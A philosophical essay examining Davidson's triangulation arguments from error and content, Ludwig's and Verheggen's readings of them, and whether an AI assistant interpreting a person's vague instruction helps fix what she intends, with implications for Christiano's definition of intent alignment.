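# Davidson's triangulation argument and whether an AI interpreter helps to fix what a person intends

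## What does it mean to say that an AI could help make your intentions what they are?

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) was an American philosopher of mind and language. He held that a person's thoughts have content (they are about something and represent it as being a certain way) only because that person has interacted with another speaker and with a world they share. He called this interaction triangulation. If he was right, what people think and intend depends partly on whom they have talked with, which raises the question of whether an AI system can be one of those partners. The answer matters to AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want, because that aim seems to assume that what a person wants is already settled before the AI tries to serve it.

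Suppose Nadia runs a small library and for two years has planned it almost entirely in conversation with an AI assistant. One day she tells it, "Keep the reading room for local people." The town has a college nearby, and many of its students commute in from elsewhere. Nothing Nadia has said or done, or is disposed to say or do, settles whether those students count as local. If a colleague had asked her the day before, she would have had no ready answer and might have gone either way depending on how the colleague phrased the question. The assistant takes the students to be local and drafts rules that let them in. She accepts the draft and from then on uses "local" that way herself.

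Did the assistant discover her intention, change it, or help to create it?

If the assistant discovered Nadia's intention, then she already intended to let the students in and the assistant worked this out. But the case gives the assistant no evidence of that intention, and nothing in her behaviour or dispositions that evidence could reveal. If the assistant changed her intention, then she first intended something definite, such as a room for residents only, and the draft led her to intend something else. Nothing in her behaviour or dispositions supports that earlier intention either. The remaining possibility is that her intention didn't settle whether students were allowed in until the assistant read it one way and she went along with that reading.

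A sceptic will say that Nadia had a vague intention, the assistant made a suggestion, and she formed a second, more exact intention. People do this with colleagues every day, and nobody concludes that colleagues are part of what gives one another's thoughts their content. I think most people's first reaction is something like this, and it is reasonable.

Causing an intention is different from being part of what makes it the intention it is. A friend who persuades Nadia to open her business on Sundays causes her intention but has no part in making it an intention about Sundays. Co-constitution is the stronger relation, in which an interpreter is part of what gives the intention its content.

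A familiar idea in Davidson's work is that a state's past can help make it the kind of state it is, as well as cause it. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, gives the example of sunburn. Only the sun can cause a sunburn, so two patches of skin could match in every intrinsic respect while one is a sunburn and the other, burned by a lamp, is not. He thought the same was true of words and thoughts. Whether someone is thinking of our moon depends partly on her past dealings with it, and two people could match physically from the skin inwards while only one of them has our moon in mind. On this view, the moon helps determine the content of a thought, but Davidson needed the triangulation argument to give a second speaker a similar role.

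### Content, intention and interpretation

A "that" or "to" clause gives the content of a mental state, as in "she believes that the room is full" or "she intends to open the library". Philosophers call states with such content propositional attitudes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, lists intention among them, along with belief, desire, hope and fear. Attitude and content can vary separately. For example, Nadia might fear that students will fill the reading room, or hope that they will. The puzzle about "local" concerns only the content of her intention, since nobody doubts that she intends something.

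The content of an intention also limits what a person does intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes his example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action under several descriptions. The man intentionally turns on the light but does not intentionally alert the prowler. Similarly, Nadia lets the students in when she approves the rules, but she may not have let them in intentionally if she skimmed the draft. Her later use of "local" is better evidence that she adopted that reading.

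How does anyone work out the content of another person's thoughts? Davidson studied an extreme version of the task, radical interpretation, in which the interpreter starts from scratch, with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of the speaker's mind. He adapted it from W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai!" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out the interpreter's steps:

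- She records that this speaker held "Gavagai!" true on Saturday at noon, with a rabbit in view.
- After enough such cases she generalises: speakers of this language hold the sentence true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit.
- She then infers a claim about meaning: the sentence is true, for a given speaker at a given time, if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker then.

The last step is harder than it looks because the sentences people hold true depend on both what their words mean and what they believe. The interpreter has to work out both from the same evidence. If a speaker also shouts "Gavagai!" at a hare, the word may cover hares, or he may have mistaken the hare for a rabbit.

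Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter must assume that the speaker reasons more or less logically and mostly believes what she would believe in his position, especially about things in plain view. She can still decide that he is wrong about the hare if that makes more sense given what she knows of him. But she can't drop these assumptions altogether, because she couldn't interpret a speaker with no discernible consistency. She then revises the meanings and beliefs she attributes to him, each in light of the other, until they fit together.

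The whole includes desires and values. In her introduction to *Problems of Rationality*, Marcia Cavell explains that for Davidson an interpreter must, to some degree, fit another person's attitudes, including evaluations, to her own scheme. That is harmless when there is plenty of evidence, but no further evidence is available to settle how to interpret Nadia's "local". One interpreter could reason that a sensible librarian likes a busy reading room, and another that a small town library exists for the people who live in the town. Both interpretations make Nadia rational and largely right, so the principle of charity doesn't settle which one to adopt. The choice then depends on the scheme of the interpreter, in this case the assistant.

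Up to this point, interpretation could be merely a method of finding out. Interpretationism says something stronger: to have certain beliefs, desires and intentions is to be correctly interpretable as having them. On this view there is no further fact, behind the best interpretation, for it to match or miss. (Note "interpretable". The definition does not require that anyone actually does the interpreting, and so it does not by itself give Nadia's assistant a role.)

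Many philosophers would not accept the argument past this point. Chalmers contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter works from behaviour, with David Lewis, who asked how to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the facts about that person as a physical system. Chalmers adds that the behaviour-based programmes have gradually fallen out of favour. On Lewis's view, a fact about Nadia's brain might settle whether she meant to include the students, and then the assistant could have discovered her intention after all. It is hard to say what such a fact would be like, since it would make no difference to anything she is disposed to say or do. But the case as described rules it out only for those who think that behaviour and dispositions are all the evidence.

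### Indeterminacy and the two temperature scales

An interpretation is indeterminate when others are equally good and no fact makes one of them the correct one. This differs from ignorance, where such a fact exists but the interpreter doesn't know it. Davidson followed Quine in thinking that all interpretation is somewhat indeterminate. Evidence bears on a theory of the speaker's whole language at once, so an interpreter can change her reading of one sentence, adjust her readings of others to compensate, and arrive at a second theory that fits the speaker's behaviour as well as the first.

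Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about what words mean. Davidson drew a milder conclusion, using a comparison to measurement. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody infers that its freezing point is unreal or in dispute. Both readings represent the same temperature, and the rule F = 1.8C + 32 converts any reading on one scale to the other.

*A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski 1994) quotes another of Davidson's examples, about how much someone values three options. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how the options compare, so do −17, −2 and +13. Each number in the second set is fifteen times the corresponding number in the first, minus 32, so the order and the equal spacing are the same. In Davidson's words, indeterminacy "marks the fact that certain apparent distinctions are not significant". The meaning of someone's words is then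 the structure that all the equally good interpretations share, much as the temperature is what the two scales have in common.

Davidson's comparison doesn't fit Nadia's case very well, because the two readings of "local" conflict rather than being two notations for one fact. On one reading the rules should admit a student who commutes, and on the other they should turn her away. No conversion rule makes these the same instruction. Both readings allow residents to use the room and exclude passing tourists. If the content of Nadia's intention is what the good interpretations share, then on the day she gave the instruction it included residents, excluded tourists, and left open whether commuting students could use the room. This is indeterminacy in the sense defined above, but it is a gap in the pattern, whereas Davidson's comparison concerns different descriptions of a complete pattern.

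Davies (1999), in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, discusses the general view behind the comparison, that ascribing an attitude to someone locates a psychological state in a space of measurement, as a reading in degrees locates a temperature. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) separates indeterminacy about what words refer to from indeterminacy about which sentences are true, and considers whether measurement has a counterpart to each. Nadia's case involves indeterminacy about truth, because the two readings disagree about whether "this student is local" is true. That disagreement has practical consequences, since somebody has to decide whether to open the door.

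### What intent alignment requires

The standard definition of intent alignment comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he called an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." (The more general word for H is principal, the person on whose behalf the AI acts.) He called this property "alignment" in that paper, but by his 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP he was calling it "intent alignment", which distinguishes it from broader uses of "alignment" that also cover whether the results are good.

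The definition concerns what the AI is trying to do, so an aligned AI can still fail. In Christiano's example, an assistant thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to get H what H wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading, on which the AI aims at "whatever H wants", under that description. On the *de re* reading, the AI would have to aim at the thing H in fact wants, the oranges, so the assistant would not count as aligned. On the *de dicto* reading, knowing more about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

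In the apple case, H prefers oranges whether or not the assistant knows it, so the assistant can be wrong about it. Nadia had no such preference for her assistant to get wrong. Christiano also expected an aligned AI to ask when a question is worth the interruption, and asking Nadia would certainly have been more considerate than drafting. But it would not have uncovered an existing answer, because she would have had to make up her mind on the spot, perhaps swayed by the wording of the question.

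Christiano wrote "wants", but the puzzle is about what Nadia intends. These differ, since she may want the roof mended without intending that the assistant ring a roofer. For an explicit instruction the difference is small, and both attitudes need content. The post lists "what H wants" as an open problem, harder than saying what it is for an AI to try, and counts clarifying it as part of alignment work.

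Writers on alignment still refer to Christiano's post. Posts that link to it include *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* (December 2025), *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* (August 2026) and *Attunement, not alignment* (September 2026). These links are weak evidence about how many of the writers accept his definition.

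### The argument in four premises

Davidson's view of content and Christiano's definition combine into an argument:

1. Interaction with an interpreter and a shared world fixes content.
2. Current interpreters count as well as past ones.
3. An AI can be such an interpreter.
4. What holds of simple thoughts holds of intentions.

Conclusion: no definition of intent alignment is independent of the AI.

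The first premise of this argument is Davidson's. The later premises extend his view to a situation he was not writing about, and the conclusion concerns Christiano's definition.

Davidson developed the first premise in essays from *Rational Animals* (1982) to *The Emergence of Thought* (1997). He argues there that a second creature helps to fix which thing in the world a thought is about. This claim is much stronger than interpretationism, which requires only that someone could interpret Nadia correctly.

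Davidson's treatment of malapropisms comes closest to supporting the second premise. Mrs. Malaprop says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" and her hearers understand her to mean "a nice arrangement of epithets." As Pietroski explains Davidson's account, hearers start with a prior theory of what her words mean and revise it on the spot into a passing theory, and communication succeeds to the degree that speaker and hearer share the passing theory. So the current conversation affects how words work in it. But Mrs. Malaprop intended to speak of epithets before anyone understood her, and her hearers recovered that intention. Nadia had no intention about the students to recover, so malapropisms don't give the premise enough support.

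Davidson himself set a condition that the third premise must meet. According to Cavell's introduction, he rejected Alan Turing's proposal that a computer thinks if its typed answers pass for a person's. Good answers show a grasp of syntax, but to mean anything by its words, the computer would also need a history of engaging with other speakers and with objects in the world. A machine might meet that condition, but fluent conversation with Nadia does not show that her assistant does.

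As for the fourth, Davidson held that reason-explanations identify intentions by their contents, just as they identify beliefs, so an account of content that left intentions out would be odd. But his account works best for beliefs about things in plain view, such as a rabbit, which both causes the belief and is what the belief is about. An intention about next year's admission rules has no such object that both parties can see. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the greater the distance between features of a speaker's situation and the sentences the speaker holds true, the more freedom an interpreter has in explaining them. Someone could take that freedom as room for an AI to help fix content, or as a sign that the simple cases are a poor guide.

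Even if all four premises are true, they do not support the conclusion as worded. They show at most that an AI *can* help to fix what a person intends. The "no definition" conclusion also requires that the AI has actually done so for the principal in question, and that there is no other standard for her intentions, such as the verdict of an imagined interpreter with all the evidence. A more modest conclusion would be that, for some people and some intentions, the AI has helped to fix what the principal intends.

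If a second assistant read "local" as "resident in the town" and Nadia went along with that instead, she would end up intending to keep the students out, and both assistants could count as aligned. This alone proves little, because a persuasive friend can also lead her to different intentions about Sundays. But if Nadia already intended to close on Sundays, the friend would be talking her out of an existing intention. When she gave her instruction about the reading room, she had no intention about the students for either assistant to be faithful to. An auditor who came a year later would find one, and it would agree with whichever rules she had accepted.

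## How are two people and a shared world supposed to fix what a thought is about?

Davidson borrowed the word "triangulation" from surveying. A surveyor can work out how far away a tree is without walking to it. She lays out a baseline of known length and, from each end, measures the angle between the baseline and her line of sight to the tree. If the baseline has length b and the angles are α and β, the tree is b / (cot α + cot β) from the baseline. With a 100-metre baseline and two 45-degree angles, the distance is 50 metres. A measurement from only one end would give her the tree's direction but not its distance.

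In *Rational Animals* (1982), collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), Davidson imagines being bolted to the earth. He might deal quite successfully with the objects around him, but he would know only that each lay somewhere on a line running outwards from him, and he could not give content to the question of where they were. He thought people would be in a similar position about truth if each had only one point of view, because they could not make sense of a difference between how things seem and how they are. A second person supplies another point of view, and language is the baseline between the two.

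Commentators usually find two arguments in Davidson's essays on triangulation, a division that *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* describes as standard. The argument from error is about how anyone comes to have the idea of being wrong. The argument from content is about what makes a thought concern one thing and not another. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2011) criticises both in *Triangulation Triangulated*, but he also sets them out as numbered premises, which helps to show where each could fail.

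### The argument from error

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog barks at the oak. Malcolm thought it right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson replied that the oak was also the oldest tree nearby, and asked whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. In a person these would be different beliefs, and we could tell them apart by asking a few questions, but it is hard to make sense of the distinction for a dog. It is also hard to see how the dog could believe anything to be a tree without having many other beliefs about trees, such as that they need water or that they burn. Davidson concluded that nobody can have just one belief, because which belief it is depends partly on how it relates to many others.

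Davidson accepts that people successfully explain what dogs do by talking about their beliefs. But he points out that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. That person would be wrong, even if they had no better explanation.

His main claim goes further than the need for many beliefs. He thinks that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the *concept* of belief. His example is a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. The man is surprised. Being surprised is more than being startled, and more than dropping one belief and picking up another. He has to notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, so he has a belief about a belief, namely that it was false. Davidson holds that anyone with a general stock of beliefs must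 be open to surprises like this. And to understand that a belief can be false is already to have the idea of objective truth, of a world that is a certain way whatever anyone thinks about it. (He does not mean that people must think about their beliefs all the time. They need only have the concept.)

Many creatures tell things apart well without meeting this condition. In *The Problem of Objectivity* (1995), Davidson describes an earthworm that eats poison. The worm has not taken one thing for another, though an onlooker may call this a mistake. The poison provided a stimulus and the worm ate. He similarly describes a robot designed to find energy, defend itself and learn. Its designers can call some of its behaviour mistaken because they built it for a purpose, but nothing in the description gives the robot its own idea of a mistake.

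Surprise cannot explain how a creature gets the idea that what it thinks may differ from what is the case. In 1982 Davidson treated surprise as a sign that a creature has this concept, but by 1995 he was stressing that surprise presupposes it. Someone who believes there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and sees none is surprised only because he already distinguishes what he thought from what is the case. Further experience does not obviously explain the idea either. Davidson compares the senses to messengers who bring all our news of the outside world. A person who doubts the first messengers gains nothing by asking more of them.

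Communication would be enough to show that two people have the idea of a false belief. If they disagree about whether there is a coin on the table, they must both be thinking about the same table, and each must see that the other's view of it could be right or wrong. Under the principle of charity, an interpreter tries to find a speaker both right and rational. Ludwig points out that these aims can conflict, because what the speaker does may make more sense if she has made a mistake. Interpreters therefore have a regular use for the idea of a false belief.

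In Ludwig's reconstruction, the argument runs as follows:

1. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have the concept of error, and so the idea that things are a certain way independently of what it believes.
2. A creature has the concept of error only if there is room in its experience and behaviour for it to apply that concept correctly.
3. There is room for this if, and only if, the creature shares a language with another and communicates, or has communicated, with it.
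4. So only a creature that shares a language and has communicated has the concept of error (from 2 and 3).
5. So only such a creature has the concept of belief (from 1 and 4).

If belief requires the concept of belief, a creature that has never communicated has no beliefs. On Davidson's view, it then has no desires or intentions either, since these depend on beliefs.

The "only if" half of premise 3 is the hard part. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that communication is the only way to arrive at the idea of objective truth. He said he could think of no other way, and he offered the comparison with the man bolted to the earth in place of a proof.

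In the same essay, Davidson discusses Donald Weiss's example of Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone while people watch him through one-way mirrors. Arthur heats a piece of metal, hammers it and finds that it won't flatten. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them. But he thinks Weiss's vocabulary begs the question, because it presupposes that Arthur's movements are those of a thinker. Someone who finds Weiss's description natural has a reason to doubt premise 3, and nothing in *Rational Animals* forces them to give up that reason.

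### The argument from content

Davidson thought that the most basic thoughts are about whatever has typically caused thoughts of the same kind, a view he called perceptual externalism. *Epistemology Externalized* (1991), in a passage Ludwig quotes, gives the example of someone in whom seeing cows has typically caused a certain state. Because of that history, she can think "There's a cow" even when no cow is present.

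But the cow is only one link in a long causal chain. Earlier links include the events that led to cows existing, and later ones include the light travelling from the cow to her eyes and the activity of her nerve endings. If a thought is about whatever regularly causes it, the nerve endings look like a better candidate than the cow. Activating them in the right way would produce her response even if the field were empty, whereas a cow on a dark night may produce no response. Why, then, is her thought about the cow rather than another link in the chain?

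Davidson argues in *What Thought Requires* (2001) that an explanation of how anyone comes to have a concept of cows can't start from the fact that people have one. He is objecting to the answer that a thought is about a cow, rather than the matching pattern of nerve firings, because people have a concept of a cow and no concept of the pattern. The philosopher Tyler Burge, who held that a perceptual belief is about its normal cause, gave an answer of this sort. Davidson replies that causes operate in the same way whichever of them people have words for.

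His own answer is clearest in *The Second Person* (1992), where he describes a child learning the word "table":

- The child babbles, and when it makes a sound like "table" in plain view of a table, an adult rewards it. After some repetition the child says "table" when there are tables about. It responds alike to different tables, so it groups them together.
- The adult also groups tables together, without effort and without having to think about it.
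- The adult groups the child's noises together too, and hears each one as another "table".

There are now three patterns of similarity: the child groups tables together, the adult groups tables together, and the adult groups the child's responses together. One line runs from the child to whatever causes its response, and another runs from the adult to whatever causes the adult's. These lines cross at the table and no nearer, because different light reaches each person's eyes and they share no nerve endings. A third line connects the child and the adult, who are responding to each other, and completes the triangle. Davidson says the stimulus is where the first two lines cross. In *What Thought Requires* he calls it the *nearest* cause the two have in common, presumably to exclude earlier shared causes, such as the carpenter who made the table.

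Davidson says explicitly that triangulation is more than a method by which the adult finds out what the child is responding to. The problem isn't one of verification, because "without a second creature responding to the first, there can be no answer". A single creature's responses, however complex, could not show that it was thinking about something at a distance rather than something on its skin. In the introduction to the book, he describes triangulation as "a performance that (when fully fleshed out) bestows a content on language", and contrasts this with one person's grasping a meaning that was already there. This brings him close to what the previous section called co-constitution, since the second person helps to give the thought its content.

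Ludwig reconstructs the argument in eleven steps. He uses "basic facts" to mean facts about how a creature interacts with its environment, described without mentioning meaning or thought.

1. Basic facts are the fundamental ground for saying that a creature means or thinks anything.
2. So if a creature has a thought about its environment, the basic facts must enable us to determine the object of that thought.
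3. To do this, we must find a common cause of some common response that is a better candidate than all the others.
4. If we consider a creature alone, we cannot. We can class its responses as alike in many ways, and each class has many common causes that are equally good candidates.
5. So a lone creature's interaction with its environment is not enough for it to have a thought about that environment.
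6. When two creatures interact with each other and with their environment, the basic facts can allow us to identify the common cause of a response they share.
7. So circumstances like these are essential if a creature is to have thoughts about its environment.
8. The interaction must also be complex enough before we can attribute thoughts to either creature.
9. It is complex enough only if the basic facts justify interpreting it as communication.
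10. So a creature has thoughts about its environment only if it communicates, or has communicated, with another.
11. A creature that cannot think about its environment cannot think at all.

Conclusion: only a creature that communicates, or has communicated, can think.

Given Step 1, Davidson can't simply say that the child has tables in mind. That is the fact he wants to ground, so he has to begin with causes and responses. Beginning there commits him only to the claim that two creatures could not differ in what they think without some difference in the basic facts. Ludwig stresses that it does not commit him to *defining* thought in terms of causes and responses, which Davidson always said was impossible.

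Ludwig regards step 6 as the central idea. It would be modest if the only alternatives to the table were the child's eyes and skin, but the lines also cross at other things.

### Distance, aspect and the two lionesses

Where there is a table, there is also a brown surface, a rectangular shape, a quantity of wood and a piece of furniture. The child and the adult see all of these from their different positions, so the point where their lines of sight cross does not show which of these things the word "table" is about.

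In a 1999 passage quoted by Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, Davidson acknowledges that the causes of a solitary person's responses are "doubly indeterminate: with respect to width and with respect to distance". Claudine Verheggen calls the first the aspect problem and the second the distance problem. The distance problem is to determine which link in the causal chain, from the far object to the nerve endings, a response is about. The aspect problem is to determine which feature of the object it is about. For example, when someone shouts "Gavagai!", the cause could be the rabbit or, in the examples Verheggen (2019) gives in *Donald Davidson: Looking Back, Looking Forward*, the rabbit's fur, speed or loveliness.

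Davidson thought that creatures without language could solve the distance problem. In his example, two lionesses hunt a gazelle, each watching both the gazelle and the other lioness and adjusting to what the other does. An observer can say that they are responding to the gazelle and not to events in their own eyes, because the gazelle is the common cause of what both do. This primitive triangulation gives the lionesses no concept of a gazelle, and nothing about the hunt settles whether they are responding to it as a gazelle, as food or as a thing that runs away.

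In linguistic triangulation, two people respond to each other in speech, and each can see that the other may be mistaken. Adults do this as well as children. In a 1998 essay, Davidson describes someone who points at a bird and asks her companion what it is, and the companion answers, "A cormorant." The learner already has plenty of concepts, but her companion has to determine which of them the new word goes with.

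In *What Thought Requires*, Davidson uses a short scene to show what speech adds to the lionesses' hunt. Two people see a lion, and each hides behind a tree and sees the other hide. After a few such encounters, either may hide on seeing the other hide, even without seeing the lion. Then one day both see the same lion, but poor light or a tree obscures one person's view, and he reacts as he normally would to a gazelle. The other expected him to hide, and his failure to do so is the first thing that could prompt the thought that he has made a mistake.

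Davidson says that the scene does not explain how anyone comes to have that thought. It shows only the sort of conditions in which the idea of error could arise. In *The Second Person* he had argued that language is also necessary. For each person to know that the other is reacting to the same thing, each must know what the other has in mind, and for that they must communicate. But they don't have to share a language in the ordinary sense. If the only two speakers in the world were a Sherpa speaker and an English speaker, they could still understand each other.

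This last point separates Davidson from a view that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein, that a learner makes a mistake when she uses a word in a way her teacher would not. Suppose she points at a bull and says "cow". She may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or she may be correctly using a word that, for her, covers both. Her teacher's disagreement is consistent with either possibility. Davidson suggests checking her use of related sentences, such as whether she agrees to "That's an udder" in front of cows but usually not in front of bulls. He thinks the more important step is learning to explain errors, with sentences like "I thought it was an oasis". Once she can do this, there is a clear difference between getting something wrong and using a word differently.

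### Verheggen's reading

On the usual interpretation, the argument from error and the argument from content are independent, so one could succeed even if the other failed. Verheggen thinks they are connected. On her reading, speakers need the idea of being objectively right or wrong in order to fix what their words are about.

She first sets aside the distance problem. She thinks it is not really a problem, because we can correctly describe an animal as reacting to things around it even if it has never triangulated with anyone. The argument then depends on the aspect problem.

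Verheggen argues that the world doesn't come already sorted into kinds, since any two causes of a response are alike in many ways and different in many others. More regularity doesn't help, because a perfectly regular response to rabbits is also a perfectly regular response to rabbit fur. Nor does adding more people who passively make the same noise. We could look to the speaker's reactions to see which causes she groups together, but then, as Davidson points out, we have to ask what makes those reactions alike. Verheggen concludes that speakers themselves must help fix what their responses are about, by treating some causes as the same and others as different.

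Verheggen thinks that a person who had always been alone could not fix what her thoughts are about. She could treat this rabbit as the same as yesterday's. But for her use of a word to be correct or incorrect, there has to be a difference between what is the same and what merely seems the same to her. Because she has only her own point of view to consult, Verheggen thinks she could draw this line only wherever she pleased, so it would not be a real line.

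Two people who talk are better placed because they can disagree about what is in front of them. Suppose a hearer guesses that "gavagai" means anything furry. He says it of a fox, and the speaker shakes her head. He tries it on a shorn rabbit, and she agrees. If he still thinks she has misjudged one of the animals, they can look at it again, and neither can win the dispute just by insisting. Through many such exchanges, they narrow down the cause and therefore what the word means. Verheggen, like Davidson, denies that people must mean by a word what their community means by it. Not every word needs such a history, since people explain many words using others, but some of a speaker's words must go back to exchanges like these.

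An obvious objection is that if the two people *decide* which causes count as the same, "the same" apparently just means "what seems the same to both of us", and two people would be no better off than one.

Verheggen answers that speakers settle together what would make the use of a word correct, but they do not decide whether that condition is met. Suppose that Nadia and a colleague agree that "local" will cover anyone who lives in the town or is enrolled at its college. A young man who lives in another town tells them that he is a student there. They believe him and call him local. If he dropped out last year, they are both wrong, however firmly they agree. Their agreement fixed what "local" requires, but whether he is local depends on whether he is actually enrolled.

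On Davidson's view, this distinction means that a conversation partner may help to fix what Nadia's words and thoughts are about without making any of her beliefs true. It also explains how the content of a thought could depend on two people and still concern a world that does not depend on them. It is less clear how far such a standard extends. An agreement that covers residents and tourists might not settle how to treat commuting students, and then there would be no condition for the facts to meet or fail to meet.

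### Why the account goes in a circle

Verheggen's second reply to the objection is that, to reach their agreement, the two speakers already had to distinguish what is the same from what seems the same. But then people seem to need a language in order to do what gives them one. The speakers would have had the idea of error before they had finished fixing what their words meant, and they could hardly have argued about rabbits without meaning something by what they said.

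Verheggen accepts that the account is circular. She says we can think of people as having fixed the causes of their utterances only if we think of them as having a language. The circle would ruin an attempt to define meaning in terms that do not mention it, or to explain stage by stage how a child acquires a first language, but she argues that Davidson was attempting neither. He offers necessary conditions for meaning something, not sufficient ones.

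Marriage gives a rough parallel. Nobody can be a wife without a spouse, and a spouse is someone who is also married. This is useless as a definition of marriage and doesn't explain how people come to marry, but it is true, and it rules out being married alone. Verheggen thinks that Davidson's argument similarly rules out meaning something alone, and that it shows that a person comes to mean things by her words at the same time as she comes to grasp the idea of error. That would be a substantial result, but it wouldn't explain how babbling turns into speech. In *The Emergence of Thought* (1997), Davidson doubted that we have a vocabulary for describing the stages in between.

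The circle also exposes a disagreement about what the argument has to achieve. In Ludwig's version, causes and responses, described without mentioning meaning, have to single out the table at step 6. If too many things lie where the lines cross, the argument fails. Verheggen can grant that too many things lie there, because on her reading the speakers, who already mean something, single out the table. But she must deny that a solitary person could tell the difference between being right and seeming right to herself.

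## Does Davidson's argument show that a second person is needed?

People often discover their own mistakes when nobody else is around. If this gives them a use for the idea of being wrong, the argument from error fails, because it requires that only communication can do this. The argument from content has a different weakness, which is that two people who respond to the same thing also share many other causes, and it isn't obvious why their thoughts should be about one shared cause rather than another.

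### Can one person supply both points of view?

Ludwig imagines someone who sees a man on a hillside and walks towards him. Two minutes later she looks again and sees only a small, withered tree. Her beliefs that a man was there and that a tree is there now don't contradict each other by themselves. But she also believes that two objects can't occupy the same place, that trees don't take root in a couple of minutes and that men don't turn into trees. She can't consistently keep all these beliefs, and the sensible one to give up is her belief that she saw a man.

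She could give it up without thinking about her beliefs at all. But if she has the idea of a false belief, she has a use for it here, because what happened makes better sense if she supposes that she was wrong two minutes ago. She has then had the two points of view on one world that Davidson wanted, one after the other.

Robert Briscoe (2007), in *Communication and Rational Responsiveness to the World*, gives a more everyday example. A man working in a library thinks his dog can wait for its walk until he has finished. He remembers what happened to the carpet before, recognises the thought as wishful and hurries home. He has considered a claim and refused to endorse it, which already involves distinguishing what he was inclined to think from what is so. Briscoe uses the case against Robert Brandom, who defended a more elaborate version of Davidson's argument, but it works equally well against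 Davidson.

Davidson could reply, as he did about surprise, that these people can recognise a mistake only because they already have the idea of one. This is true, but it is just as true of two people talking. In *Davidson and Husserl on the Social Origin of Our Concept of Objectivity*, O'Madagain considers a speaker who says "gavagai" a thousand times near rabbits and then says it when there are none. If her hearer concludes that she has a false belief, he already had the idea of one. If he instead notices that his own expectation was wrong, he didn't need her, because he could have learned the same thing from a red berry that tasted sour or a branch that broke under him.

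Ludwig's second case involves two creatures but no shared language. It is Malcolm's dog again, barking up the wrong tree. We explain the barking by saying the dog has a mistaken belief about where its quarry went, and we have no better way to predict what it will do. So we seem able to recognise another creature's mistake without talking to it.

Davidson argued that nothing in the dog's behaviour shows whether it thinks of the tree as an oak or as the oldest tree. Ludwig replies that this shows only that our concepts are finer than the dog's. Several of our descriptions may fit its state equally well, just as one temperature can be given on several scales. Davidson introduced this comparison himself, so he could hardly object to it. He also can't reply that creatures without language have no thoughts, since that is what he is trying to prove.

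The dog example is weaker evidence than the hillside example. It shows at most that a creature can make a mistake without being able to speak, since the people who recognise the mistake do speak. Someone who agrees with Davidson about heat-seeking missiles will also say that a successful explanation may still be false. Neither objection applies to the person on the hill. She presumably speaks a language too, but she doesn't use it to find her error, and Davidson is the one who claims that a creature without a language could never be in her position.

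### Who has the only say?

Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, denies that someone who has always been alone could correct herself in the way these examples suggest. Such a person "would always have the only say" in any disagreement with herself, so whatever seemed right to her would be right.

*Triangulating on Thought and Norms* quotes an example from Verheggen's earlier book. A solitary woman has regularly found blackberries in a certain bush, and one day the bush is bare. She might conclude that the same bush is now empty or that she took a wrong turn. Verheggen thinks nothing obliges the woman to draw one conclusion rather than the other, and either will count as correct by her own standards. Two pickers who disagreed would have to settle the matter between them.

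This example seems to start with a woman who already has thoughts, which Davidson says she can't have. Verheggen explains that the argument is a reductio. She assumes that the solitary woman has thoughts in order to show that this can't be true. If the woman cannot draw a real distinction between being right and seeming right, she lacks the idea of objective truth. Without that idea she has no thoughts, so we must reject the assumption that she does.

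The argument's form is fine, but its main step is doubtful. Ludwig asks whether wrong decisions don't have consequences. Suppose the woman decides that she took a wrong turn, retraces her steps and arrives at the same bare bush beside the same odd-shaped rock. She could explain this away too, perhaps by supposing there are two such rocks. But one of the two pickers could also explain away her companion's disagreement, by supposing that he is joking or means something else by "same".

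Briscoe makes a more general version of this objection. Suppose a solitary creature has only "schmeliefs", states that resemble beliefs except that they can't be correct or incorrect. If it gains a companion, what the companion says and does will only cause more schmeliefs. The creature could use the companion's reactions as a check only if it could perceive whether they fitted the facts, and in that case it could already have checked its own reactions. A mismatch between the two creatures' reactions isn't in itself an error either. If their noises don't yet mean anything, the mismatch shows only that they tend to make different noises.

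Verheggen's distinction between setting a standard and meeting it doesn't seem to show that a second person is needed, because a solitary woman seems able to set a standard too. She might decide that a sound she makes applies to the bush by the stream, and then misapply it to another bush in the fog. The reply has to be that her standard isn't real because she can change it whenever it suits her. But two people can also change a standard together whenever it suits them, and Verheggen doesn't conclude that their standard isn't real.

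A companion makes it easier for a person to notice her mistakes, since he may object when she would never have thought to check. This is a reason to expect people who talk to one another to have a better grasp of error, but it doesn't show that someone who had never talked to anyone couldn't grasp it at all.

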